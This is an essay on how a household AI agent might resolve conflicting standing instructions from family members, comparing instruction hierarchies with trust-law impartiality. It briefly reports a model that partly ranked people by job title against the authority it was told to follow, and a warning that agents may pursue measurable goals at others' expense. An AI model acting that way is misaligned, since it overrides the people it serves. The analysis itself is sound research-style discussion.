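# How an AI assistant should weigh conflicting instructions from several members of a household

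## One agent, several people: what the problem is

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for people as well as answering their questions. It books appointments, fills in forms, pays bills and turns down the heating. Many agents serve one person. When a household shares one, two spouses, their children and an elderly parent may all give it instructions, and it will eventually receive two that it cannot both carry out. Deciding what it should do then is only partly an engineering question. Courts and theorists of group choice have long dealt with the disputes that arise when family members share a trustee, a lawyer or a bank account.

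### Principals, beneficiaries and fiduciaries

A principal is a person an agent acts for and takes instructions from. Someone who asks a broker to sell shares is the broker's principal. Co-principals are two or more people who together appoint one agent for the same matter, such as a married couple who hire an estate agent to sell their house.

A beneficiary is a person whose interests the agent or trustee must serve, whether or not that person may give instructions. If a grandmother leaves money in trust for her six-year-old granddaughter, the trustee must manage it for the girl's good, but she cannot order the trustee to spend it. One person can be both principal and beneficiary, as most adults in a family are on at least one subject.

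A fiduciary is someone legally bound to act for another's benefit and not their own, such as a trustee, a guardian or a lawyer. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot itself owe a fiduciary duty. Fiduciary law is still a useful comparison because judges have had to decide what a human fiduciary should do when the people they serve want different things.

### Why standing instructions are harder than spoken ones

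A standing instruction, such as "never let the account fall below $10,000", stays in force until someone changes it. It is difficult to handle because it takes effect later. If a woman tells the agent to turn up the heating while her husband is in the room, he can object and the agent can wait while they settle it. But a rule she wrote in March may first matter at two in the morning in November, when a payment falls due and everybody is asleep. The agent still has to do something, and even holding the payment back favors one side, because it gives the person who opposed the payment what they wanted.

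Checking for conflicts when people give instructions helps only partly. Two standing instructions can be compatible at first and conflict months later, when a balance drops or a timetable changes. By then the agent may have no record of why anyone wanted the rule. A $10,000 minimum balance is worded the same whether someone set it to keep money for emergencies or because their spouse overspends, but only the person saving for emergencies might gladly make an exception for a leaking roof.

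People also rely on standing instructions. A man who has asked the agent to message him whenever his father misses a dose of medicine will take silence to mean that his father took it. If the agent stops following the instruction without telling him, he is worse off than if he had never given it.

When all the instructions come from one person, an assistant can usually resolve a contradiction by following the later instruction, because people may change their minds. That rule doesn't carry over to two people. A husband's new instruction isn't evidence that his wife has changed her mind, and if the assistant always followed the latest instruction, either of them could get their way by being the last to repeat theirs.

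### The products

In July 2026, Axios' *AI moves into family life* described household AI as changing from an on-demand assistant into "an always-on presence". Its examples included an Ohio mother and her two teenage daughters, first profiled in the New Yorker, whose use of AI ranged from household logistics to emotional support. Two products that reached American homes that September make conflicting instructions a practical problem.

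The first, Google's CC, began in late 2025 as a tool for one person. It read its user's Gmail, Calendar and Drive and sent a briefing each morning. According to the Q&A on Google Labs' *CC* page, it could email only that user, and it replied privately even when the user copied it into a group conversation. On 17 September 2026, Google extended it to groups, starting with families and households (Shane, 2026, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families*).

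The household version of CC has its own Google account, and up to six people can connect to it. Oberoi (2026), in *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family’s unpaid intern*, explains that members share things with CC much as they would with a friend's account, and that CC has access only to what each member chooses to share. A parent can have every email from a child's school forwarded automatically. CC puts the dates into a family calendar, fills in permission slips and activity registrations, draws up shopping lists and meal plans, and asks when it lacks a detail. Its memory of the family grows with use. Every connected member receives the same morning brief, which lists who needs to be where, what remains to be done and what got done the day before, according to Lilly (2026) in *Google Gives Families Their Own AI Agent To Manage Daily Chaos*.

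Google has said more about the boundary between the household and the outside world than about boundaries inside the household. Blake (2026) reports in *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent* that CC responds only to members of the group and will not share information or take outside actions without permission. Oberoi adds that it does not submit forms or make payments by itself. "Permission" is clear when an agent has one user, but with six it could mean the permission of whoever asked, of the member whose information is at stake, or of everybody, and Blake does not say which. Oberoi says the members manage CC together and mentions no ranking or separate roles among them. None of the three writers reports a rule for what CC does when two members give it conflicting instructions. Google may still have one, but a family that learned about CC from this coverage would not know of it.

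Google assigns roles in an older product, the Google Home app, which households use to control shared devices. Google recommends Admin access for "trusted partners or people who co-manage the home with you" and Member access for people who should have limited permissions. An Admin can add and remove people and delete the home from the app. A Member can change device settings or household automations only if an Admin has switched on Settings access for them. These roles determine who may change the thermostat, but they don't resolve a disagreement between two Admins about the temperature, since both have the same powers.

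Meta, by contrast, built its agent, Muse, around a single person, and each Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, isolated from other users' agents (Meta, 2026). Muse launched on 8 September 2026 for people in the United States aged 18 and over (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It keeps working after its user closes the app, and it can act on details that the user mentioned only once. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything that Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks its user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something, and it keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do. But Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails* reports that it can complete "low-risk" tasks without sign-off. Users can connect services including payments, health and smart-home functions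 (ChannelNews, *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent Can Send Emails, Make Payments & Shop*).

Meta's announcement doesn't address families, shared use or conflicting instructions, but people have used Muse for families anyway. In Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse as an AI house manager for my family*, published in October 2026, Amanda Caswell described handing it the administration of a family of five, whose calendar had been spread across a phone, the fridge, a chat with her husband and sticky notes. In an arrangement like Caswell's, the agent has one principal but helps organise several people's days. It faces no contradictory orders because only one person gives any, though the other four might have given different ones.

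### A household with five conflicts

Imagine a household of four. Ana and Ben are married. Mia, 15, is their daughter. Karl, 79, is Ben's father and lives with them. They share one agent, which can reach the joint bank account, Mia's phone, Karl's pill dispenser and the thermostat, and which takes instructions from all four of them. Over some months they have given it these:

| Conflict | Standing instructions | Facts |
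|---|---|---|
| Savings | Ana: never let the joint account fall below $10,000. Ben: pay a $4,000 deposit for the roof on the 1st. | The account holds $12,000. |
| Phone | Ana: turn Mia's phone off at 21:00. Ben: turn it off at 23:00. | Mia has one phone. |
| Questions | Mia: keep my health questions private. Ben: send me a weekly report of them. | Mia puts these questions to the shared agent. |
| Pills | Karl: tell nobody if I skip a dose. Ben: message me each time he does. | The agent can tell when Karl skips one. |
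| Heating | Ana: 19°C. Ben: 20°C. Mia: 21°C. Karl: 23°C. | One thermostat controls the whole house. |

The savings conflict depends on the amounts and the timing. Paying the deposit would leave $8,000, which is $2,000 under Ana's floor. If $2,000 of wages arrived on the 30th, the agent could obey both spouses, and neither would learn that their instructions had nearly conflicted. The agent could also pay only $2,000 and keep to the floor, though a roofer may not accept half a deposit.

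Whether the parents' instructions about the phone conflict depends on what Ben meant. If he meant "no later than 23:00", switching the phone off at 21:00 satisfies both parents. If he meant that Mia may use it until 23:00, her parents disagree about two hours every night. A sensible agent would ask him, and he could answer in a few words.

Asking is riskier with the pills, because to find out whether Ben would accept not being told, the agent would have to reveal that Karl had asked it to stay silent, and Ben could guess the rest. Mia's health questions raise the same problem. The agent also can't take back a report once Ben has read it, whereas it can reset a thermostat in the morning and the family can rebuild its savings.

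Heating is the mildest of the five and the only one in which all four people have named a temperature. The agent can compromise by choosing a temperature in between, but whatever it sets, at least three of them will not get the one they asked for.

The safeguards that Google and Meta describe would not settle much of this. If the family used CC, which makes no payment by itself, somebody would have to approve the deposit on the 1st. Ben would approve it, and the balance would fall to $8,000. The approval step would protect the family from an agent's mistake, but not Ana from a payment Ben approved. Separate copies of Muse would do no better, because Ben's would check with Ben before paying. If both copies had access to the thermostat, and a one-degree change counted as low-risk, they could keep switching it between 19°C and 20°C all winter.

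### Three questions in one

People arguing about any of these cases tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: who may instruct the agent, whose interests count, and who breaks a tie.

There is little doubt that Ana and Ben may both instruct the agent about the savings, because they own the account jointly and are co-principals. The dispute over the pills is almost entirely about who may instruct the agent. Karl is an adult, and the law presumes that adults have decision-making capacity, the legal ability to make a particular decision, until someone disproves it. If Ben has no authority over his father's medicine, his instruction was only a request from a worried son, and the agent has no conflict between equal instructions to resolve. Mia is 15, so her parents hold parental authority, the legal power and duty to decide for a minor child. Reasonable parents disagree about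 whether that authority extends to reading her questions about her own body.

The people whose interests count include some who have no right to instruct the agent. Mia and Karl have no say over the joint account, but the leaking roof affects them too. The family version of CC is open only to adults, as Blake notes, and Muse has a minimum age of 18, so Mia could not give instructions to either as a user. Her parents could still give either agent her school emails and appointments, and it would then help to run her life without her having any way to tell it anything.

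A deadlock can arise only once the other two questions have answers. Principals are in deadlock when they have equal authority, they conflict, and no agreed rule resolves the conflict. Ana and Ben are in deadlock over the savings, and over the phone too if Ben meant what Ana fears he meant. One of the spouses, a rule they accepted beforehand, an outsider, or the agent has to break the deadlock. If the agent does, it is no longer just carrying out the family's decisions.

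The heating shows how much the answers depend on one another. If only Ana and Ben may instruct the agent about the thermostat, the requests differ by one degree, but if all four people may, they differ by four. If only the parents may instruct it but everyone's interests count, the right setting might be higher than either parent asked for, because a 79-year-old man may need the warmth that the others merely like.

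### Five positions

There are five main views of what the agent should do. The first is that it should follow a chain of command, in which instructions from higher-ranked members override those from lower-ranked ones. The second is that it should act like a trustee with a duty of impartiality, giving due regard to each beneficiary's interests, which need not mean equal shares. The third, joint consent, is that it should act on a shared matter only when every principal concerned agrees. The fourth is that authority should be divided by subject and person, so that Karl might have the last word on his pills and Mia's parents on her bedtime. The fifth, aggregation, is that the agent should use a fixed rule to combine everyone's preferences into one score for each option, then pick the option with the highest score.

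## Rank the members and obey the highest

An agent that follows a chain of command only has to check who gave each instruction and how that person ranks. It doesn't have to judge whether 21:00 is a better bedtime than 23:00. Developers already train language models to rank a company's instructions above those of its customers, so a household ranking would extend an existing method.

### The case for a ranking

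If Ana outranks Ben, they both know in advance that the agent will keep $10,000 in the account on the 1st. Ben can then talk to Ana about the roof beforehand, instead of hearing from the roofer that no deposit arrived. If the agent judged each dispute on its merits, neither of them could be sure what it would do.

An agent that chose between Ana and Ben on the merits would also need views on family life, and the company behind it would be setting teenage bedtimes in every home that used it. A ranking lets the company avoid taking sides. OpenAI makes the general version of this argument in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), saying that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

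A ranking is also easy to audit. Suppose the log shows that Ana ranks first, that she set a floor, and that the agent paid the whole deposit anyway. The family can tell that the agent made a mistake without discussing household finance. If the agent's only instruction had been to treat everyone fairly, they would first have to agree on whether the payment was fair.

Ordinary software can also enforce a ranking, because comparing two ranks takes no judgment. Operating systems have long given programs different levels of privilege to limit what untrusted ones can do. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) criticizes language models for treating every instruction as if it had full privileges, whoever wrote it, and proposes training them to defer to the more privileged source.

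Finally, one person usually opened the account and provided the payment card. That person can disconnect the agent, so a rule that gives everyone else more say will last only as long as the account holder tolerates it.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and it contains a detailed ranking. The version of 27 October 2025 has five levels of authority:

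1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary by product or by characteristics of the user, such as age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. **User:** instructions from the people who use it.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the default against swearing.

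Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. If Ana forwards an email from Mia's school, an instruction in it to pay for a trip is just information.

When a request arrives, the model first collects the candidate instructions, which are everything in the Model Spec and all unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the level of the section or message that contains it. The model then discards any instruction that seems to be a mistake or conflicts with the wording or implied intent of a higher one. It also discards any instruction that a later message at the same level contradicts, overrides or makes irrelevant, and then follows the rest.

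When two root principles conflict, however, OpenAI says the model should default to inaction, regardless of the order in which they appear.

### Two parents with the same rank

In the October 2025 text, all end users share one role. A message has fields for its role, recipient and content, among others, but none for its author's name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes two later updates to the document. One in December 2025 added principles for users under 18, and another on 18 August 2026 dealt with teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises and the limits of the assistant's capabilities. Neither summary mentions several people sharing an assistant, though both refer to small edits without listing them.

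So Ana and Ben are both "user". Suppose Ana tells the agent on Monday to turn Mia's phone off at 21:00. On Tuesday Ben tells it to let Mia use the phone until 23:00. His message contradicts hers, has the same authority and came later, so the agent should ignore hers. On Wednesday Ana repeats her instruction, and the agent turns the phone off at 21:00. At 21:01 Ben can repeat his. Neither parent has any reason to stop, because whoever stops first loses, and neither gains anything by explaining themselves better.

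A parent's standing instruction could also disappear without anyone contradicting it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows longer than the model can process, OpenAI shortens it in a way that favors the newest and most relevant parts. An old instruction could therefore be cut, and the parent would have to notice that it was gone.

This applies the text to a case that OpenAI did not write it for. The main general complaint in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, was that the examples often come from a "most convenient world", and a single user who changes their mind is an easier case than two parents who keep disagreeing.

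A company could avoid the problem without departing from the Model Spec by labeling each message with its sender and ranking the family members in its developer instructions, which take priority over anything Ana or Ben types. OpenAI stresses that the document covers the model, not the whole product. But the company would still need to choose a ranking and have a model that could follow it consistently.

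### Finer ranks, or one administrator

In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow a longer ranking. They point out that models traditionally treat everyone in a group chat as one "user", though the chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members. They propose tagging each instruction with a number and telling the model to follow the lower-numbered instruction when two conflict. A household agent might tag Ana's instructions 1, Ben's 2, Karl's 3 and Mia's 4.

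The test consisted of 853 tasks with up to 12 ranks. In the coding half, the model had to solve a programming problem while following 12 style rules, some of which contradicted each other. One rule might require two-space indentation and another tabs, and the model had to follow the higher-ranked one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, passing 42.7% of all tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. Going from 6 ranks to 12 in the coding tasks lowered models' scores by 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points. The 6-rank version contained no conflicts, so the drop reflects the added conflicts as well as the added ranks.

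A family of four would be much easier than these tests. Zhang and colleagues failed a model on the whole task if it missed a single winning rule, and they used models from early 2026. Letting a model reason for longer also helped, raising GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%. A result that is harder to dismiss came from changing the numbers slightly while keeping their order the same. This should have made no difference, just as a thermostat should behave the same whether the software writes Ana's rank as 89 or 91. But between 3.7% and 17.1% of the coding results flipped from pass to fail or back, depending on the model.

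Two instructions can also have the same rank, in which case Zhang and colleagues tell the model to follow the later one. If Ana and Ben share the top rank, each can again override the other by repeating an instruction.

Having a single administrator is the simplest way to rule out ties. Google Home comes close, with its Admins and Members, but Google suggests making a partner an Admin, which makes ties possible again between partners, who are the most likely to have them. With Ana as sole administrator, the agent always has an answer. The floor stays, Mia's phone turns off at 21:00 and the heating stays at 19°C. But Ben, who owns half of the savings, can win a dispute only by persuading Ana, and an administrator has the tools to watch a spouse or shut them out.

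### Ranking as a hard constraint

The models' unreliability doesn't have to rule out this approach if they don't make the final decision. The software around a model, called a "harness", passes it messages and carries out its actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision", and a separate permission layer determines what happens. That layer also covers anything that starts the agent when nobody is there, as standing instructions often do.

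That layer needs a precise rule. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, give the agent a problem that amounts to this:

$$\text{choose } a \text{ in } F \text{ to maximize } w_1U_1(a) + w_2U_2(a) + \cdots + w_NU_N(a).$$

Here *a* is an action, *N* is the number of people, and *U<sub>i</sub>* measures how well the action serves person *i*, given that person's private information and authority. Somebody outside the system sets the weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, which determines how much person *i* counts in the total. The agent looks for the action with the highest total in *F*, the set of actions that a written policy allows given the information the users share. Ranking belongs in that policy as a hard rule that forbids any action that satisfies a lower-ranked request at the expense of a conflicting higher-ranked one. A second hard rule forbids revealing private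 information to anyone the policy doesn't authorize.

If Ana ranks above Ben in the savings conflict, the formula limits the payment to the roofer to $2,000, because the account holds $12,000 and Ana requires at least $10,000 to stay in it. Within that limit, the agent does what it can for Ben. It pays $2,000 if the roofer will accept half the deposit, and nothing if not.

Ben's weight has no effect on the limit, even if the leak is about to bring down a ceiling and Ana would hardly miss the $2,000. In a plain weighted sum, a large enough benefit to Ben could justify paying the full $4,000, but making Ana's rank a hard constraint rules that out. Likewise, if Ana ranks first, the heating stays at 19°C however badly the cold affects Karl. The constraint makes the agent predictable by making it ignore how much each person has at stake.

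### Harness-MU

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) turns a similar formula into working software. Before the model runs, a component called the Gatekeeper looks up what each user may see. A Mediator then draws up a plan that keeps the highest-ranked users' demands and includes other users' demands only where they are compatible. A separate copy of the model writes to each user without seeing the other users' histories. Finally, a program that uses no language model blocks any reply containing protected text, and sends replies back for revision if they break a rule it can check mechanically, such as a word limit. The system stores a record of each run that an auditor can read.

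Fan and colleagues tested this approach with four models. In the privacy tests, which included users who falsely claimed authorization, no protected text reached an unauthorized user, whereas three of the four models had leaked some in the ordinary single-agent set-up. When users' instructions conflicted, the share of the top-ranked users' requirements that were met rose from 31% to 78% for GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model, and from 87% to 97% for DeepSeek's model.

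Those are large gains, but the system depends on the model more than its design suggests. Software fixes the ranks, but the Mediator, which decides whether two demands are compatible, is a prompted language model. The paper's example is easy, with one user who wants a text to end "Yours sincerely" and another who wants "Best regards". With Mia's phone, the main difficulty is deciding whether the instructions are compatible, which depends on what Ben meant by 23:00. A permission check can't settle that and can only enforce whichever interpretation the model produces.

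The average score per user stayed between 14% and 18% when instructions conflicted. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the system often having to reject lower-ranked users' requests, which is what the ranking is meant to do. In a family, though, the same people would be ranked lowest every day.

Their formula requires the agent to satisfy every core goal of every user with the highest rank. If Ana and Ben share that rank and both instructions are core goals, the agent must keep $10,000 and pay $4,000 out of $12,000. It can't do both, so it has no permitted action.

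### Where the rank comes from

All these papers study how to obey a ranking that already exists. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted party assigns the ranks and specify that end users don't. Fan and colleagues forbid the Mediator to change the ranks. Yang and colleagues invented office workers and ranked them by job, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive.

Yang and colleagues call a fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation". In real use, they write, authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on ownership, delegation or consent, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions. A couple has no equivalent of an office's organization chart, now that the law no longer ranks husbands above wives. A model may also rank people differently from how it was instructed. One of the four models they checked partly followed job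 titles when these contradicted the authority it had been told to follow.

Suppose that Ana set up the agent, that Ben pays for it, and that Ben is older than Ana. Each fact suggests a ranking:

| Conflict | By set-up: Ana, Ben, Karl, Mia | By payment: Ben, Ana, Karl, Mia | By age: Karl, Ben, Ana, Mia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Keep the $10,000 floor | Pay $4,000 | Pay $4,000 |
| Phone | Off at 21:00 | Off at 23:00 | Off at 23:00 |
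| Questions | Ben gets the report | Ben gets the report | Ben gets the report |
| Pills | Ben gets the messages | Ben gets the messages | Nobody hears |
| Heating | 19°C | 20°C | 23°C |

Having set up the agent is a poor reason to rank someone first, since installing it has no bearing on whether the roofer should get his deposit. Paying for it is a slightly better reason. It could justify giving Ben the last word on renewing the subscription, but not control of savings that he and Ana own together. Ranking by age lets Karl keep his missed doses private, which may well be right, but only because he is the one taking the pills. The same ranking would let him overrule both parents about Mia's phone, and Mia herself loses under all three rankings.

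OpenAI's reason for ranking developers above users doesn't apply to a household either. It gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Mia can't switch to another family if hers restricts her too much.

Ranking does work when one person clearly has authority over the subject and the other doesn't. If Mia tells the agent to buy concert tickets with money from her parents' joint account, it should refuse because the account isn't hers. But her parents' ownership of the account doesn't establish whose instructions should come first on other subjects.

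A defender of ranking can answer that the family should choose the order itself. Ana and Ben could agree in January that Ana makes the final decision, and have the agent record it. Many couples already let one person manage their money. The agent would be as predictable as under any other ranking, and both of them would have given the consent that Yang and colleagues ask for.

But under this answer, the agent obeys Ana because Ben agreed to it. The authority comes from both of them, and the ranking is a convenient way to use it, so Ben must be able to withdraw his agreement. If Ana can use her rank to refuse the change, Ben permanently lost his say by agreeing once in January. If either of them can cancel the ranking, it lasts only while both still want it, and a disagreement about the ranking itself leaves them deadlocked again.

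They would probably not agree on one order for everything, either. Ben might give Ana the final say about the savings in return for the final say about the phone, and Karl would be unlikely to let either of them decide about his pills. The family would then have divided authority by subject instead of using a single ranking. Mia, at 15, can't bargain with her parents on equal terms, so even if all three adults accepted a ranking, it would apply to her mostly because they said so.

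## Serve all members impartially, as a trustee must

Trustees often serve several members of one family whose interests conflict. An agent that behaved like a trustee would consider how each decision affects all four members of the household, whatever their rank. It would have to find out whether Karl is cold, for example, which an agent that follows a ranking never has to do.

### What a trust is

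In a trust, a settlor supplies property that a trustee manages for the beneficiaries, as Gordon explains in *Trusting Trust* (2015).

Suppose Karl's late wife, Helga, left $1,000,000 in trust, with a bank as trustee. The terms of the trust, set out in her will, give Karl the income for life and Mia the capital when he dies. The bank legally owns the money but may use it only for Karl and Mia. Northern Trust's *Trustees Guiding Families* points out that if the bank abuses its discretion, a court can remove it and order it to return its fees and pay damages. A trustee that is unsure what to do may also ask the court for directions.

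### Due regard, not equal shares

The duty of impartiality appears in section 803 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most American states have adopted in some form. Maine's version, *Impartiality*, requires a trustee with two or more beneficiaries to "act impartially in investing, managing and distributing the trust property" and give "due regard" to their respective interests.

Due regard can't mean equal shares here, because Helga gave Karl and Mia different things. If the bank paid each of them half of every year's income, it would be taking money from Karl. Pennsylvania's version, which PocketLaw's *Impartiality* reproduces, makes explicit that the trustee need not treat the beneficiaries equally but must treat them equitably in light of the trust's purposes.

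The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, takes the same view in its summary of American trust law, the Restatement (Third) of Trusts. A comment on section 79, quoted in *Trust Administration in Illinois* (Cham, 2018), calls it "overly simplistic, and therefore misleading" to equate impartiality with equality. The comment also says that a trustee must not be influenced by personal favoritism, a grudge, an oversight, or the fact that one beneficiary "has more access to the trustee or is more aggressive".

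A shared agent could follow that last part almost word for word. Under OpenAI's text, either Ana or Ben can win the dispute over Mia's phone by repeating their instruction. A trustee must give repetition no weight, and must not overlook Karl just because he rarely opens the app.

The settlor can still favor someone openly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* requires the trustee to take account of "any manifestation of an intention to favor one or more beneficiaries". Cham reproduces a clause that requires the trustee to prefer the settlor's spouse and allows it to ignore everyone else. If Helga had written such a clause, the bank could put Karl first and still be impartial, because it would be following her preference rather than its own. Even without such a clause, a trustee deciding on discretionary payments may sometimes infer that a settlor meant a surviving spouse to come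 before the descendants.

Part of the duty concerns how the trustee reaches a decision. Northern Trust notes that under the Restatement a trustee must consult beneficiaries in a way that fairly reflects their different concerns. Cham advises trustees to get requests in writing, with the amount and the reason, keep a detailed file, and tell the other beneficiaries about unusual requests. Gordon compares a good trustee to a judge and argues that trustees should explain their decisions to the people affected, partly to keep their trust. These steps don't guarantee a fair result. The bank could interview Karl and Mia, record what they say, and still put the whole fund into an investment that pays Karl nothing for ten years.

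Impartiality is also different from loyalty, which concerns the trustee's own interests. Langbein (2005), in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty*, explains that a trustee has traditionally had to act solely in the beneficiaries' interest, and that courts will undo a trustee's deal with itself without asking whether it was fair. Langbein finds this too strict and would let the trustee prove that the deal served the beneficiaries best. The bank is disloyal to both Karl and Mia if it sells the trust its own bad loans. If it buys growth shares because its manager likes Mia, it gains nothing for itself but is still partial.

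Courts can forbid self-dealing but not the conflict between Karl and Mia, because Helga created that conflict in her will. Similarly, a duty of loyalty would bar a household agent from recommending a roofer who pays the agent's maker a commission, but it wouldn't help the agent decide whether the roof should take priority over Ana's $10,000 floor.

### Income now or capital later

Suppose the bank can buy bonds, which pay 5% interest and never grow, or shares, which pay a 2% dividend and grow by 5% a year. With bonds, Karl gets $50,000 a year and Mia eventually gets $1,000,000. Shares earn more in total, but Karl gets only $20,000 in the first year, because growth counts as capital and belongs to Mia. If he dies after ten years, she receives about $1,629,000.

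So every dollar that the bank moves from bonds to shares takes income from Karl and adds to what Mia will inherit. CALI's textbook chapter *Duty of Impartiality* quotes an older Restatement rule that requires the trustee to provide a reasonable income and preserve the capital. The trustee need not endanger the capital to earn a large income, but it must not sacrifice income just to make the capital grow. The bank could comply by holding both bonds and shares, though it would then give up part of the higher return.

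English judges met the opposite problem in *Howe v Lord Dartmouth* (1802), which concerned a will that left annuities. Suppose Helga had left an annuity worth about $100,000 that paid $15,000 a year for eight more years. Karl would collect every payment, and if he lived that long, Mia would get nothing from it. The Ministry of Justice's notes to the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* set out the rule that courts derived from the case. A trustee who held wasting or risky property without authority had to sell it and reinvest the money. Until the sale, the income beneficiary received interest on the property's estimated value, traditionally 4%, instead of the actual payments. Karl would get $4,000 a year, and the trustee would add the other $11,000 to the capital.

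The rule protected Mia, but trustees disliked it. According to the Ministry of Justice, professional drafters generally excluded it, and where it still applied, trustees either ignored it or did complex calculations over very small sums. The 2013 Act abolished it for new trusts in England and Wales unless the settlor asks for it. Trustees there must still keep a fair balance between income and capital.

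A unitrust removes the conflict by changing what each beneficiary is owed. Instead of the actual interest or dividends, Karl receives a fixed percentage of the fund's value each year. The New York State Senate's *Optional unitrust provision* sets it at 4%. If the bank held only shares, the fund would earn $70,000 in the first year and pay Karl $40,000. That would leave $1,030,000, so his next payment would be $41,200. Over ten years, ignoring taxes, fees and market swings, the choices come to this:

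| What Karl is owed | Investment | Karl receives over ten years | Mia receives at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual income | Bonds | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The actual income | Shares | $252,000 | $1,629,000 |
| 4% of the fund each year | Bonds | $418,000 | $1,105,000 |
| 4% of the fund each year | Shares | $459,000 | $1,344,000 |

Karl wants bonds and Mia wants shares when he is owed the actual income, but they both want shares when he is owed 4% of the fund. He still gets less than he would have got from bonds under the old arrangement, and they can still argue about the percentage. Cham reports that Illinois used 4% unless the parties agreed on a figure between 3% and 5%. But they can have that argument once, at the start, instead of arguing about every investment.

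A power to adjust lets the trustee reach a similar result by using judgment. The bank buys shares, collects $20,000 in dividends, and moves another $20,000 from capital to Karl. A Utah statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets a trustee do this without a court's approval if it will help in administering the trust impartially. According to an unfinished 2018 comment on the uniform act behind such statutes, circulated by the Colorado Bar Association, what is fair and reasonable to all beneficiaries is an objective question. Karl can't prove that an adjustment is unfair just by feeling that it is. New York offers trustees both tools as alternatives, as the New York courts' *Matter of Heller* explains. A power to adjust lets the trustee respond to a bad year, though the results are harder to predict than with a fixed percentage.

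Ana and Ben could similarly agree to put $600 of every $1,000 they save into a reserve and $400 into a repair fund. That would prevent many later disputes over individual payments, but it wouldn't provide the $4,000 for the roofer by the 1st.

### Giving an agent a trustee's duties

The best argument for treating the agent as a trustee is that families often need a decision when they can't agree on one, and a trustee can act while the beneficiaries are still arguing. A trustee must also consider the interests of a 15-year-old who has no right to instruct it, and must give better reasons than "Ana ranks first". An agent could do the laborious parts of the job cheaply, such as interviewing four people about a thermostat and writing up the reasons, for which a human trustee would charge more than the heating costs.

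In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, Benthall and Shekman (2023) describe a procedure for designing AI systems that uphold the fiduciary duties of whoever operates them. The designer first establishes the context in which the system will work, who its principals are and what is in their best interests. If there are several principals, the designer must combine their interests, and then check the system for loyalty and care. Benthall and Shekman favor serving people's best interests over strict obedience, because nobody can give complete instructions to a complex system. One of their examples is an email provider that briefly keeps deleted messages in case the user deleted them by accident.

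They do deal with several principals at once. Their checklist includes whose interests should dominate in a conflict and whether a duty such as impartiality applies. As in trust law, they take impartiality to rule out favoritism and self-interest but to allow unequal results. Company directors, for example, can make decisions that affect some classes of shareholders more than others. They say the agent should strike the balance by considering the purpose of the relationship.

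That gives little help with the heating until somebody decides what the purpose is. The agent could set 19°C or 23°C and be impartial either way, as long as it had proper reasons. Trust lawyers have the same complaint about their own rule. *Policing Investment Decisions of Trustees* observes that it is one thing to speak of an even hand and another to "give that alleged duty a practical bite".

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from agency law instead. It groups the difficulties under information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation to other agents, all of which can arise even when an agent has only one principal. It also warns that a capable system may achieve the goals it can measure at the expense of those it can't. This warning applies especially to an agent that weighs several people's interests. A household agent can measure the temperature and the heating bill exactly, but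 it has no sensor for Karl's feeling that he is a burden every time he asks for more heat.

### Karl and the thermostat

Setting one temperature for the whole house can favor some members over others, even though everybody gets the same. At 19°C, Ana gets what she asked for, Ben and Mia can put on sweaters, and Karl may become ill if he is frail. A trustee would have to find out whether he is. Northern Trust cites two cases in which courts held that trustees should have inquired into a beneficiary's needs. The agent could ask Karl how he feels at 21°C, whether a doctor has told him to keep warm, and how much of the day he spends at home.

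If the cold endangers Karl, his health should count for more than the others' comfort. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Northern Trust similarly advised that trustees might have to put one beneficiary's medical needs before the comfortable support of others, if the trust's terms and the settlor's intent allowed it. But Karl's health doesn't automatically entitle him to 23°C. His instruction is evidence of what he needs, but if he would be well at 21°C, the last two degrees are a preference, like Ana's for 19°C.

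Trustees also don't always have to choose one arrangement for everyone. Cham mentions splitting a trust into separate trusts for beneficiaries with different needs, and Faegre Drinker's *Helping Trustees Avoid Liability* recommends giving beneficiaries equal opportunities to use property such as a vacation home. In this house, that might mean a heater in Karl's bedroom or a warmer setting when he is home alone.

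Under trust law, however, frailty would not always justify special treatment. Cham cites a 1945 Illinois decision for the rule that a trustee can't favor one beneficiary over another, even for good reasons, unless the terms of the trust say to. By that standard, Karl's health would justify special treatment only if someone had put that in writing.

### No settlor, no purpose and no court

In Ana and Ben's house, nobody has written anything of the kind. They also expect to give the agent orders, which beneficiaries normally can't do to a trustee. The main exception is the rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), which lets beneficiaries end a trust if they all agree, are all adults with capacity, and are together entitled to the whole fund. The English court in that case let a young man have his fund at 21, although the will had told the trustees to hold it until he was 25. The rule lets beneficiaries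 take the property, but it doesn't let them tell the trustee how to manage it.

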